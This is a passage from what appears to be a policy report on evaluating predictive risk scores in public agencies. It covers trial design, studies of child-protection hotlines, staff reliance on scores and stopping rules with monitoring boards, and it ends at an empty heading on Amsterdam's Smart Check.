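A trial also needs more people when the team fails to reach many of those on its list. In the invented county, reaching 60% of the people on the list gives an average effect of 12 points, and the trial needs about 270 people in each group. If the team reaches only 30%, the average effect is 6 points and the trial needs about 1,080 in each group. An agency may therefore gain more by spending a few weeks correcting phone numbers than by enrolling people for another year.

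Johnson County could also have put all 100 monthly places in the high tier. With two and a half times as many people in that tier, the trial could have detected a difference of about eight points, but the county would have learned nothing about people outside it.

The trial did not compare the model with a simpler way of choosing people, and the model's advantage over a simple rule could be very small. In the historical test, the model's top 100 included only about nine more people who had a booking than a list based on the previous year's bookings. If outreach prevents about 7% of bookings, as the estimate of 3.7 in 51 implies, the model would prevent less than one extra booking for every 100 people approached. The advantage would be larger if outreach were more effective.

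### Highest risk and largest benefit

A county that ranks people by risk assumes that the people most likely to have a booking are also the ones whom a visit helps most. This may be false. Suppose the invented county had these two groups:

| Group | Untreated risk | Risk after the offer of a visit | Bookings prevented per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Middle scores | 35% | 23% | 12 |

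The model correctly puts the first group at the top of the list, and the county prevents fewer than half the bookings it could have. Someone who is homeless and addicted may need much more than a visit. Someone who has missed one court date may only need a reminder and a lift. In the earlier notation, the score estimates P(Y(0) = 1 | X), but the benefit is

P(Y(0) = 1 | X) − P(Y(1) = 1 | X)

People at very low risk can't benefit much from a visit, because few of them would have a booking without one. Among people at higher risk, the benefit may or may not increase with risk.

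In the Johnson County trial, outreach had its largest and most consistent effects in the high-risk tier. Its effects on arrests, bookings and jail time in the other two tiers were small and went in both directions. The researchers had hypothesized that the needs of the people at highest risk might be too great for outreach to help. The county could learn how the effects differed by risk only because the trial included the lower tiers.

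However, the tiers left a wide gap in the ranking. The high tier covered the top fifth of the scores, but the monthly lists came from the very top of that tier, and the middle tier began at around the 3,200th person. The trial therefore provided almost no information about people ranked between the first few hundred and the 3,200th, and outreach might work best for some of them. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers could have fallen more gradually in risk.

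Showing that one tier benefits more than another also takes far more people than showing that a service works. In the invented county, a trial needs about 220 people in each group to detect the 12-point effect in the middle tier. It needs about 1,400 in each group in each tier, or about 5,700 of the county's 6,000 eligible residents, to detect the difference between that effect and a 5-point effect in another tier.

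Evidence from other services is mixed. In the American scheme for unemployed people mentioned earlier, risk and benefit were generally unrelated. In Cook County, Illinois, a decision chart recommended supervised release for defendants whose predicted risk was above a threshold. Supervised release means freedom before trial under conditions that can range from counselling to an electronic tag. Liu and colleagues estimated from the county's records that supervision reduced missed court dates slightly more for defendants at higher risk. The effect also differed substantially by race and was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants. Liu and colleagues caution that firm policy advice would require deeper analysis of how and why the effects differ.

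An agency may still put the people at highest risk first because it believes they have the strongest claim. That is a moral choice, and the agency should say so instead of presenting it as the most efficient use of its money.

### Lotteries for the last places

Some agencies can get a randomised comparison with little extra effort. Suppose the invented county rounds its scores to the nearest 5%. One month, 90 people score above 50% and get places, which leaves ten places for the 30 people who score exactly 50%. The county can draw lots among those 30. The ten winners and 20 losers have the same score and differ only by chance. Liu and colleagues call this a tie-breaking design and cite an early use of it to evaluate the scheme for unemployed people.

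It is easy to defend, since the county would have had to separate those 30 people somehow. But it is slow, and it shows the effect of a visit only for people near the cut-off. It cannot show whether visits help those with the highest scores, since they always get one.

### Before and after in Allegheny County

Many agencies introduce a score everywhere at once and look for a way to evaluate it later. The simplest way is to compare results from before and after the score was introduced. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) did this for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, where they wrote that randomisation was not feasible. The tool shows staff on the county's child-protection hotline a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report.

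They compared about 31,000 children in reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 in reports from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the four months in between, when the tool produced scores only if the county already had a record of a child in the report. Under that rule, many babies whose parents were well known to the county got no score.

The main measure was the share of investigated children for whom the county took further action, or who were reported again within 60 days. A higher share would suggest that staff were choosing the right cases to investigate. The share rose from 42.9% to 46.6%.

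They also used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a change, extends it, and checks whether later results depart from it. By this estimate, the share rose by 10.2 points when the tool was introduced (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.2), and the gain then shrank. The same records suggest an improvement of about four points or an initial one of about ten, depending on what one assumes would have happened without the tool. Among children whom staff decided not to investigate, the share with no new report within 60 days fell from 85.0% to 84.3%, a change that could be due to chance.

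Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that staff correctly chose about 24 more children a month for investigation, almost all of them white. The main measure rose from 39.3% to 46.4% for white children, but only from 47.3% to 47.5% for Black children.

The evaluation's weakness is that the county changed other things at the same time. Hotline staff, who had mainly gathered information, began recommending decisions to their supervisors. The county also stopped requiring a home visit before staff could dismiss a report about a child aged four to six, and began requiring one for children taught at home and for some families with repeated reports. Staff who have to recommend a decision might choose more carefully even without a score. The evaluation therefore reports the effects of the tool "and associated policies", and its data cannot separate the tool's effects from those of the policies.

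The measure is also a problem because the county decides whether to take further action after an investigation. The share would rise if caseworkers simply became more willing to open cases. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe their outcomes as process measures and leave it to counties to judge how these relate to children's safety. The evaluation is reasonable evidence that decisions changed after the reform, but much weaker evidence that the score changed them. It does not show whether children were safer.

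A before-and-after comparison would have misled Johnson County, because jail bookings fell sharply when the pandemic began. Any programme launched a few months earlier would have appeared to reduce bookings. Comparing the county with a similar one that kept its old procedure could have revealed the mistake, provided that the pandemic affected both in the same way.

### Either side of a threshold in Wisconsin

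Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labels the pupil as low, moderate or high risk. Pupils who score just below a fixed threshold get the high-risk label, and those just above it get the moderate-risk label. These two groups should be nearly identical in other ways, so a sudden change in graduation rates at the threshold is probably due to the label. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

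The design relies on nothing else changing at the threshold. That is plausible here because the state, not the schools, calculates the scores. But the state must keep the original scores, or nobody can tell later who was close to the threshold.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and that the moderate label, compared with the low one, raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Liu and colleagues summarise these effects as weak or null, but "inconclusive" would be more accurate. The interval for the high-risk label includes an increase of ten points, which would be a great success for a school programme.

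The estimate is this uncertain even though the researchers had records for about 215,000 pupils. Only 1,888 of them were close enough to the threshold for the high-risk comparison and lived in districts that used the system. A small agency's estimate would be far less certain. If the invented county compared the ten people just above its cut-off with the ten just below it every month, it would have 120 on each side after a year. Even by the simplest calculation, it could detect only effects of about 18 percentage points or more.

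The comparison also measures only the effect of one label instead of another on pupils near the threshold. Pupils with the moderate label could still get help, so it does not show the effect of having the whole system compared with having none. It also does not show what happens to the pupils most at risk of dropping out.

The system ranks pupils well. About 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk. But the scores' accuracy differed by race. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, the predicted chance of graduating was about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for others. A school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would therefore have helped white pupils before others who were just as likely to drop out.

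Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether Wisconsin needs individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything known about a pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as its size and local incomes. They then compared the 11% of pupils each model rated at highest risk. On-time graduation rates were 61% for the full model's list and 68% for the school-based model's list. If help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping the pupils on either list would produce the same number of extra graduates, and the school-based list is cheaper and easier to explain. Its main drawback is that it overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools.

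The argument assumes that help raises the on-time graduation rate by the same number of percentage points in both groups. If help instead prevents a fixed share of dropouts, helping the pupils chosen by the full model would prevent about a fifth more of them, because 39% of those pupils failed to graduate on time, compared with 32% of those chosen by the other model. The records don't show how much help achieves at different levels of risk, so they can't settle which assumption is right. A trial could test this by giving extra support to randomly chosen pupils from each list.

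## How far do officials rely on the scores, and with what results?

Reliance is how much a risk score changes staff decisions. An agency can measure it by comparing the decisions staff make with and without the score. Agreement, the share of decisions that match the score, is easier to measure, but it can be high even when reliance is zero, because staff might have made the same decisions without the score.

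Suppose the invented county stops working straight down its list and lets supervisors choose whom to visit. For each resident, the model recommends a visit or no visit. Two supervisors review 100 residents each:

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that would have matched the model anyway | 85 | 50 |
| Decisions changed to match the model | 0 | 25 |
| Final agreement | 85% | 75% |

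Supervisor A agrees with the model more often than Supervisor B does, but A would have made the same 100 decisions without it, while the model changed a quarter of B's decisions. Ordinary records contain only the final decisions, so A would appear to rely on the model more.

The total number of visits is no better as a measure, because it stays the same if the scores lead B to add ten people and drop ten others. A score can also change a decision without bringing it closer to the model's recommendation. For example, a supervisor surprised by a high score may reread the file and find a good reason not to visit.

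Over-reliance means following a score when other available information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls this automation bias, a term from psychology, and describes two forms. In an error of omission, an official fails to act because the tool raised no flag. In an error of commission, an official acts on a mistaken flag despite evidence against it. Under-reliance means disregarding a score that would have improved the decision. One cause is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

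Officials can depart from a score without under-relying on it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a child-protection worker may believe a score and still have good reason to decide otherwise, because the score covers only one of the things that matter. Somebody may have investigated the family last month, or the caller may have described nothing that amounts to abuse.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

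A software fault created an accidental test of whether staff on Allegheny County's child-protection hotline relied too heavily on their screening tool. The tool bases its 1-to-20 score on each child's estimated risk of a new report and of placement in foster care, and shows the highest result for any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report. After the tool launched in August 2016, the fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete family histories. Most of the resulting errors were small.

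De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) repeated the analysis with more robust methods in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They again found that staff appropriately overrode wrong scores in most cases and avoided errors of omission when a score was too low. But they also found slight automation bias when dismissing a report required approval.

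These workers were well placed to notice mistakes in the scores because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. A low score for a family with extensive records would have seemed odd.

However, the finding is weaker evidence of careful checking than it seems. A worker who ignored the tool and decided from the family's records would also agree less often with the wrong scores, because only the correct scores fully reflect those records. Decisions did move closer to the scores after the launch, which suggests that staff were using them, but the county changed other hotline policies at around the same time.

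Officials may also be better at catching errors in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny research examines decisions but not what happened to the children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) examines both, using a trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned whether a household's score was available to the team, and each household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681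 children.

The score, again from 1 to 20, came from a model that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The model mainly used records of the family's past contact with child protection and had no information about the new allegation. Staff could already look up nearly everything it used. They did not have to consult the score, but their notes show that they did so in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. The true figure is probably higher, since a team could read a score and forget to record it.

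Teams investigated about 30% of reports, and having the score did not change that rate. To find out whether the children fared better, Grimon and Mills linked the county's data to hospital records from the whole state. They counted visits from 30 days after a child's first report in the trial:

| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score available | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
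| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

The 21% fall in injury admissions is the best-known result, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. None of the six results is significant at the 5% level, but all six are in the same direction, and an index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. A simpler method, which counts each visit of these kinds once, gives a 13% fall (p = 0.10).

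The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%. That is about 20 children, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. They found no significant effect on new reports or on removals to foster care, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

This is promising evidence that the scores helped to protect children, but it comes from one trial with a borderline result, and the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

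### How the score might have helped

Staff who had the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often than staff without it. In both groups, the investigation rate was almost the same from the lowest scores to the highest. An agency that measured only how often decisions agreed with the scores would have concluded that staff were not using the tool.

Officials had reasons not to follow the scores. Colorado law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. It forbids an investigation if the allegation would not count as abuse or neglect, however high the score. Many high-scoring families also already had a social worker. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been through an investigation in the past year.

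Grimon and Mills argue that the score helped staff choose better on other grounds. Their main evidence comes from the children whom nobody investigated after the first report. An investigation cannot have changed these children's outcomes, so any difference between those whose teams had the score and those whose teams did not should reflect whom the staff chose not to investigate. These children did 0.06 standard deviations better on the harm index when the score was available, which suggests that staff were passing over children in less danger, though the result is significant only at the 10% level. Investigators, who had not been told the scores, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not.

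When the score was available, the teams' notes were more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", by about four percentage points each. Almost all the reduction in harm came from difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the team talked for at least 15 minutes. Perhaps the score summed up a long family history and left the team more time to think about what had changed.

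That account is plausible but hard to prove. The researchers chose the lists of words themselves, and a team might mention family history only because it had a score to discuss. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that any reminder to consider the family's history would have worked as well as the score. The account also depends on investigations preventing a good deal of harm, because otherwise directing them at different children could not have made children safer.

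The results for different groups are even less certain. The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a problem with a software command.

When staff could not see the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. The gap nearly vanished when staff could see the scores. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared contain as few as 23 children. These numbers are too small to expect the same effect elsewhere, though the finding is a good reason to run a larger trial there.

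### A rule that nobody tried

The trial could not test whether the children would have been safer if the algorithm had made the decisions, because the law sometimes requires an investigation and sometimes forbids one, regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

They used the children whose teams had no score, and divided them into four groups:

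| Staff's decision | Algorithm's decision | Assumed outcome under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As recorded |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | As recorded |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | As recorded, so losing the investigation does no harm |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | Better than recorded, by an assumed amount |

The assumption in the third row favours the algorithm, because some of those children would probably have been worse off without an investigation. The researchers then tried a range of values for the benefit in the fourth row. The staff who had the score did better than the algorithm alone unless the researchers assumed that an investigation improved a child's harm index by more than one standard deviation, which is about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not.

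The paper concludes that people and algorithms together outperform either one alone, but the difference from the algorithm alone was not statistically significant, so that part of the conclusion is too strong. The calculation shows no obvious advantage in replacing the staff's judgement with the score, even on generous assumptions. It also suggests that relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families than staff investigated.

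A milder rule would let staff decide most cases but require an investigation above some score. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.07 for the difference). Staff who could see the scores seem to have already found most of the children whom such a rule would catch.

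### The developers' part in the research

Rhema Vaithianathan, the economist behind the New Zealand model, and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the Colorado tool. The centre also gave the researchers the scores and the record of which group each household was in. Because of a coding error by the implementing partner, the chance of assignment depended on the number of siblings for a small part of the sample, and the analysis has to adjust for this. The trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein.

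Grimon and Mills work at other universities, registered their main outcomes in advance, and used hospital records that the developers did not have. These protections matter, but the result would be more convincing if a team with no link to the developers repeated it.

Vaithianathan co-wrote the next study. The Allegheny research is less closely tied to the developers, although one of its three authors, Alexandra Chouldechova, has also published research on the county's tool with Vaithianathan.

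### Morning and afternoon meetings

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool that a large county in the western United States introduced in December 2021. For technical reasons, the county's computer system could display scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. The researchers had about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child in one report.

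Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some families to a less intrusive kind of assessment. They found no such effect for high-risk reports. The effects faded over time, even though staff were consulting the score more often. They suggest that staff may have learned from the tool or begun to ignore it, or that the model may have become less accurate. These explanations call for different responses, but the data cannot distinguish between them.

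The evidence is much thinner than one would expect from 130,000 records. The regressions on screening decisions use either 6,845 or about 22,800 of them, partly because many records did not show which supervisor had led the meeting. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the agency introduced the tool. But the researchers acknowledge in the discussion that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible.

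After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Without reliable meeting times from before the launch, nobody can tell how much of that gap already existed. The direction of the estimated effect on investigation rates also depends on the method. Teams that consulted the score investigated more often than teams that did not (46% against 39%), but most of the regressions point to a small decrease.

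The study is therefore consistent with the Colorado trial. It mainly examines whether decisions moved closer to the score, and in Colorado the children seem to have benefited without that happening. The more useful lesson from it is that a tool's influence can fade while its recorded use rises.

The way scores were displayed may also have influenced staff. A score's colour changed from orange to red when it crossed from "high" to "very high", and teams were more likely to investigate cases just above that line than nearly identical ones just below it. Yet crossing from "very low" to "low" made an investigation less likely. This is hard to explain, and is a reason for some caution about both results.

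Haim and Vaithianathan propose that agencies consider investigating all high-scoring reports unless the team overrides the score and gives its reasons. They note that the score predicted removals from home better than staff decisions did. That comparison favours the tool because its developers trained it to predict removals, while staff had to judge whether the new allegation justified an investigation.

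### What staff said in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) could study reliance more directly in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* because they had transcripts of the meetings. Douglas County, Colorado, had introduced a tool that it developed with Vaithianathan's centre. None of the researchers took part in that work. The county recorded 52 meetings soon after the launch. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports, and scores were available for a randomly assigned subset of them.

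Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. They looked up the family's history, read the new allegation and discussed what to do before they opened the score. The county had told them to consider the score before making a final decision.

When a very high or very low score confirmed what staff already thought, they welcomed it and moved on. They had little use for scores in the middle. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also displayed the percentage of children at each score who later entered foster care, but the teams never discussed it. They might have found it helpful, because a score of 15 out of 20 sounds alarming but, in the other Colorado county, meant a 14% chance of removal within two years.

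When a score contradicted their judgment, staff usually found reasons to discount it. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to old events or to parents' drinking, or that it did not account for a divorce or a counsellor who was already helping. Some of these objections were sound, since the tool used no information from the new report. Others were guesses, such as the expectation that parents' criminal records would raise the score, when the model did not use those records.

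Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. A team that had planned to dismiss a report of physical abuse reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. Another had planned to dismiss an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, but after seeing a score of 20 it alerted the colleagues handling that case. Both changes led to more intervention. The researchers also report that staff decisions had no clear relationship to the scores (p = 0.72), and treat this as confirmation that the scores rarely mattered. That is weak evidence by itself, because the Colorado trial found much the same pattern alongside better outcomes for children. The transcripts are more persuasive, although they may not show when a worker changed their mind without saying so.

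The score may have had so little effect partly because of when staff saw it. In Grimon and Mills's trial, staff saw it after hearing the allegation but before the main discussion, whereas in Douglas County they saw it after forming a view, which they then defended. Nobody has tested the two orders against each other in the same agency, so other differences between the counties could also be responsible. If the order does matter, showing the score late protects staff's independent judgement but may mean that the score has little effect on their decisions.

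### Judges and young defendants

Courts provide a longer record of officials departing from scores. According to *Judging Risk*, American states have made sentencing risk tools advisory, so judges can disregard them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing when such a tool was introduced but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

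In a 2019 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Age was one reason judges departed from the scores. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they tend to score high, but judges systematically treated them leniently, as Stevenson and Doleac also reported in 2019. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance has an aim other than preventing crime, and a more accurate score would not change the decision. This leniency could count as under-reliance if preventing crime were the only aim of sentencing. An agency should therefore settle what its decisions are for before it counts overrides as mistakes.

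### What an agency should log

An agency can measure reliance directly if staff record a provisional decision before they see the score and a final one afterwards. Suppose a hotline does this for 500 reports:

| Provisional decision | Final decision: investigate | Final decision: dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate (150) | 145 | 5 |
| Dismiss (350) | 25 | 325 |

The scores changed 30 decisions, or 6%. Of those changes, 25 led to an investigation and only five prevented one, so the investigation rate rose from 30% to 34%. A manager who had expected the tool to spare low-risk families would learn from these changes that it was mostly adding investigations, which they could not have learned from the final decisions alone.

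Writing down a provisional decision may make people more reluctant to change it, as the Douglas County meetings suggest. The agency could therefore ask for provisional decisions in only a random sample of cases. In another random sample, it could withhold the score, if that is acceptable, and compare the decisions with those in ordinary cases. This would show the average effect of the score without anyone having to commit to a view first.

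For every case, the log should contain the score shown on screen, the model version, the time someone opened the score, the final decision and the names of the people who made it. The system should record the time automatically. Grimon and Mills had to infer use of the scores from meeting notes, and Haim and Vaithianathan could not use much of their study design because of bad timestamps and missing attendance records.

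Staff should also give a reason when they override a score. They could choose from a short list of options, such as new facts in the report, a recent investigation, a legal requirement, or a score that looks wrong, with room for comments. The last option could help the agency find faults. If several Allegheny workers had reported in the same week that families with long histories were getting low scores, the county might have discovered the false zeros sooner.

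An agency cannot detect over-reliance from the reasons officials give for overrides, because an official who follows a bad score has not overridden it. Requiring an explanation only for overrides also makes agreeing with the score the quickest way to finish a case. The agency should therefore ask for reasons in a sample of the cases where officials followed the score, and have an experienced colleague review those cases without seeing the score.

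The agency then needs to break the figures down by team and by month. If scores change 12% of one team's decisions and none of another's, the 6% average describes neither team, and similar families may receive different treatment. Fogliato and colleagues cite Alex Albright's research on risk scores in pretrial decisions, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after the scores were introduced. An overall override rate would not have shown that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, or that judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

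Monthly figures can show whether the score is losing influence in the way Haim and Vaithianathan describe. If staff open the score in 90% of cases but it no longer changes any decisions, the agency should find out whether they have already learned all they can from the tool or are opening it only because they have to.

### Why "a human decides" is not enough

Agencies often answer worries about a model's mistakes by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The protection this gives depends on how many of the mistakes that person catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are badly wrong, and staff override 40% of the wrong scores and 20% of the correct ones. They are twice as likely to override a wrong score as a correct one, but they catch only 20 of the 50 errors and act on the other 30. They also override 190 of the 950 correct scores, sometimes for good reasons.

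Officials need information from outside the model to catch its errors. The Allegheny workers had information from the call and the family's file, but a clerk who sees only a name and a score has no basis for disagreeing with the score. Officials also need time, and the teams in these studies had about 15 minutes for each family.

Workers must also be free to disagree with the score. A worker who dismisses a report with a high score, such as 19, may have to justify it later if the child is hurt, but is less likely to face questions for ordering an unnecessary investigation. In one Douglas County meeting, staff worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision because of the score. A rule that requires approval to override high scores but not low ones adds to the pressure to follow high scores. It may be a sensible precaution where children are in danger, but it weakens the human check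 on scores that are too high.

Human judgement can also introduce errors. When the Colorado teams could not see a household's score, they appear to have investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other children with similar scores, though the numbers were small.

An agency can test how well its staff catch errors in the model's scores before it relies on them to do so. The agency could give staff past cases with the original records, alter some of the scores, and count how many of the altered scores they reject. Staff may be more alert in an exercise than in routine work, so the test would probably overstate how well they catch errors. If they miss most of the altered scores even then, the agency should not count on them to catch errors in live cases.

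## When should an agency stop using the scores?

If staff can't catch a model's errors, the agency must be ready to withdraw the scores. It can pause, hiding the scores while it finds out what is wrong, or stop using the model for good. A stopping rule is a condition for doing either, written before the trial begins. Writing it in advance matters because by the time a problem appears, the agency has already spent the money and trained the staff, and somebody can always argue for waiting another month. A written rule also makes it harder for an official to drop a sound model after one bad headline.

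### Four grounds for stopping

An agency may have to stop because its data are faulty, because the scores do harm, because they do no better than the old procedure, or because nobody can check them any longer. Each ground needs its own rule, since the evidence arrives at different speeds and different people should act on it. The invented county might write these:

| Ground | Example of a rule | Evidence needed | Who decides |
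|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | Pause if a recomputed score differs from the live one, or if a data source's match rate falls five points below its usual level | Saved inputs and monthly counts | The analyst on duty, without asking anyone |
| Harm | Pause if people offered visits have more bookings than the hold-out group by a margin fixed in advance, or if a visit leads to a serious injury | Outcomes for both groups; incident reports | The programme's director, on the advice of an independent board |
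| No benefit over the old procedure | End if the model prevents fewer than 30 more bookings a year than the old method would | Untreated risk on both lists; the effect of a visit | The elected officials who pay for the service |
| Inability to keep checking | End if the county misses two monthly checks in a row or gives up its hold-out group | Dated reports of the checks | Nobody; use lapses unless the director renews it in writing |

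An analyst who finds a data fault should hide the scores before reporting it, because the county can confirm the fault within a day and a short pause does little harm. Recomputing a sample of scores would have revealed such a fault on the Allegheny hotline when its database queries began returning false zeros. An alarm on a control chart is weaker evidence of a problem, because a successful service can also trigger one. The county can reasonably keep using the scores while it looks into an alarm if the worst result of a wrong score is a wasted visit. An agency whose scores send investigators to people's homes should stop using them until it has looked into the alarm.

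The rule on harm needs a comparison group, but it also has to cover single events. Suppose a visit alerts the police to an old warrant and the resident is jailed for it. One such case is a reason to change how the team works, and three in a month might be a reason to stop the visits, long before any effect appears in the booking rates.

"No benefit" needs a more exact definition than "a disappointing result." Suppose the model costs the county $120,000 a year more than the old method, and the county values a prevented booking at $4,000. To pay for itself, the model must prevent 30 more bookings a year than the old method, or 2.5 for every 100 people approached. A trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect a difference that small, but the county has only 6,000 eligible residents in all.

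The county can, however, multiply two quantities that are easier to measure: the number of people on a list who would have a booking without visits, and the share of those bookings that visits prevent. Without visits, say, 50 of the 100 people on the model's list would have a booking, against 35 on the old method's list. If visits prevent 24% of bookings on either list, using the model prevents 3.6 more bookings a month, or 43 a year, and the model is worth keeping. If they prevent only 7%, as the uncertain estimate from Johnson County implies, using the model prevents about 13 more a year and the county should drop it.

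The last ground for stopping is that the county can no longer check the scores, perhaps because the analyst who understood the model has left or the jail has stopped sharing its records. The scores may still be accurate, but the county would not find out if that changed. This rule works best as an expiry date, because nobody is likely to raise the issue when checks stop.

### Stopping boundaries from clinical trials

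Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as monthly monitoring does. With four checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13%. Medical researchers keep the overall chance at 5% by using a stopping boundary, which requires stronger evidence at each check than the 5% level does.

Suppose the county's trial will have 400 people who are offered visits and 400 who are not, with a booking rate of around 50%. It looks at the results whenever another 100 people in each group have matured outcomes. With n people in each group so far and a booking rate of p, the difference needed to stop is

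z × √[2 × p × (1 − p) / n]

Of the two best-known boundaries, Pocock's uses the same z value, 2.36, at all four looks, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts at 4.05 and falls to 2.02 by the last.

| Matured outcomes in each group | Difference needed, Pocock | Difference needed, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7 points | 28.6 points |
| 200 | 11.8 points | 14.3 points |
| 300 | 9.6 points | 9.5 points |
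| 400 | 8.3 points | 7.2 points |

A single test at the end would require a difference of 6.9 points. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary raises that requirement slightly, but it would stop the trial early only for a very large effect. Pocock's boundary would stop the trial sooner, but it makes a modest benefit harder to establish.

The county can set different stopping rules for harm and benefit. If it uses Pocock's boundary for harm and O'Brien and Fleming's for benefit, the overall chance of a false alarm is still about 5%. If visits seem to be sending people to jail, the county should act on fairly early evidence. It has less reason to hurry if the visits seem to be working, since impressive early results tend to overstate the benefit.

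An agency can also stop a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit. Statisticians calculate the conditional power, which is the chance that the finished trial will show a significant benefit given the results so far. Suppose that halfway through, the people offered visits have a booking rate of 49% and the others 50%. If visits really cut the rate by ten points, and the difference so far is small by chance, the conditional power is about 25%. If the true effect is one point, it is below 1%. Trials often stop when the higher of these figures falls below 10% or 20%, so this one would continue.

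A 12-month horizon limits how many people a boundary can protect. If the county enrols 25 people a month in each group, the first 100 in each group join within four months and their outcomes mature in month 16, when the county enrols the last of the 400. Crossing a boundary at the first look could stop the county from adopting the visits permanently, but it would come too late to keep anyone out of the trial.

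Counting bookings within three months would bring the first look forward to month seven, when fewer than half the people have joined. But if a quarter of the people without visits have such a booking, the rate among those offered visits would have to reach about 41% to cross Pocock's boundary. A boundary that early can detect only large harm, so the county also needs the incident reports.

### An independent monitoring board

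The people running a large clinical trial usually do not see each group's results while it continues. A separate board reviews those results and advises them whether to go on. Outreach workers who heard that visits seemed to be failing might stop trying, and a manager who heard that visits were succeeding might start offering them to the comparison group.

The county's board could have as few as three members: a statistician, someone who knows outreach work, and someone who has received such services. None of them should have built or sold the model, or have a career that depends on its success. Before the trial, the board and the county should agree on the board's meeting dates, the boundaries, the groups whose results the board will examine separately, and what counts as an emergency.

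The board uses a boundary as a guide and does not have to follow it. If bookings rise among people offered visits in the same month that the jail changes its software, the board may want to see corrected records before it recommends anything. It may also advise stopping before the results reach a boundary if several weaker signs together favor stopping.

The board should only advise, because officials, not the board, have to answer for the service. But the county should have to reply in writing within a fixed time and publish both the advice and the reply. Otherwise a director who dislikes the advice can put off responding until the next meeting.

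### Amsterdam's Smart Check

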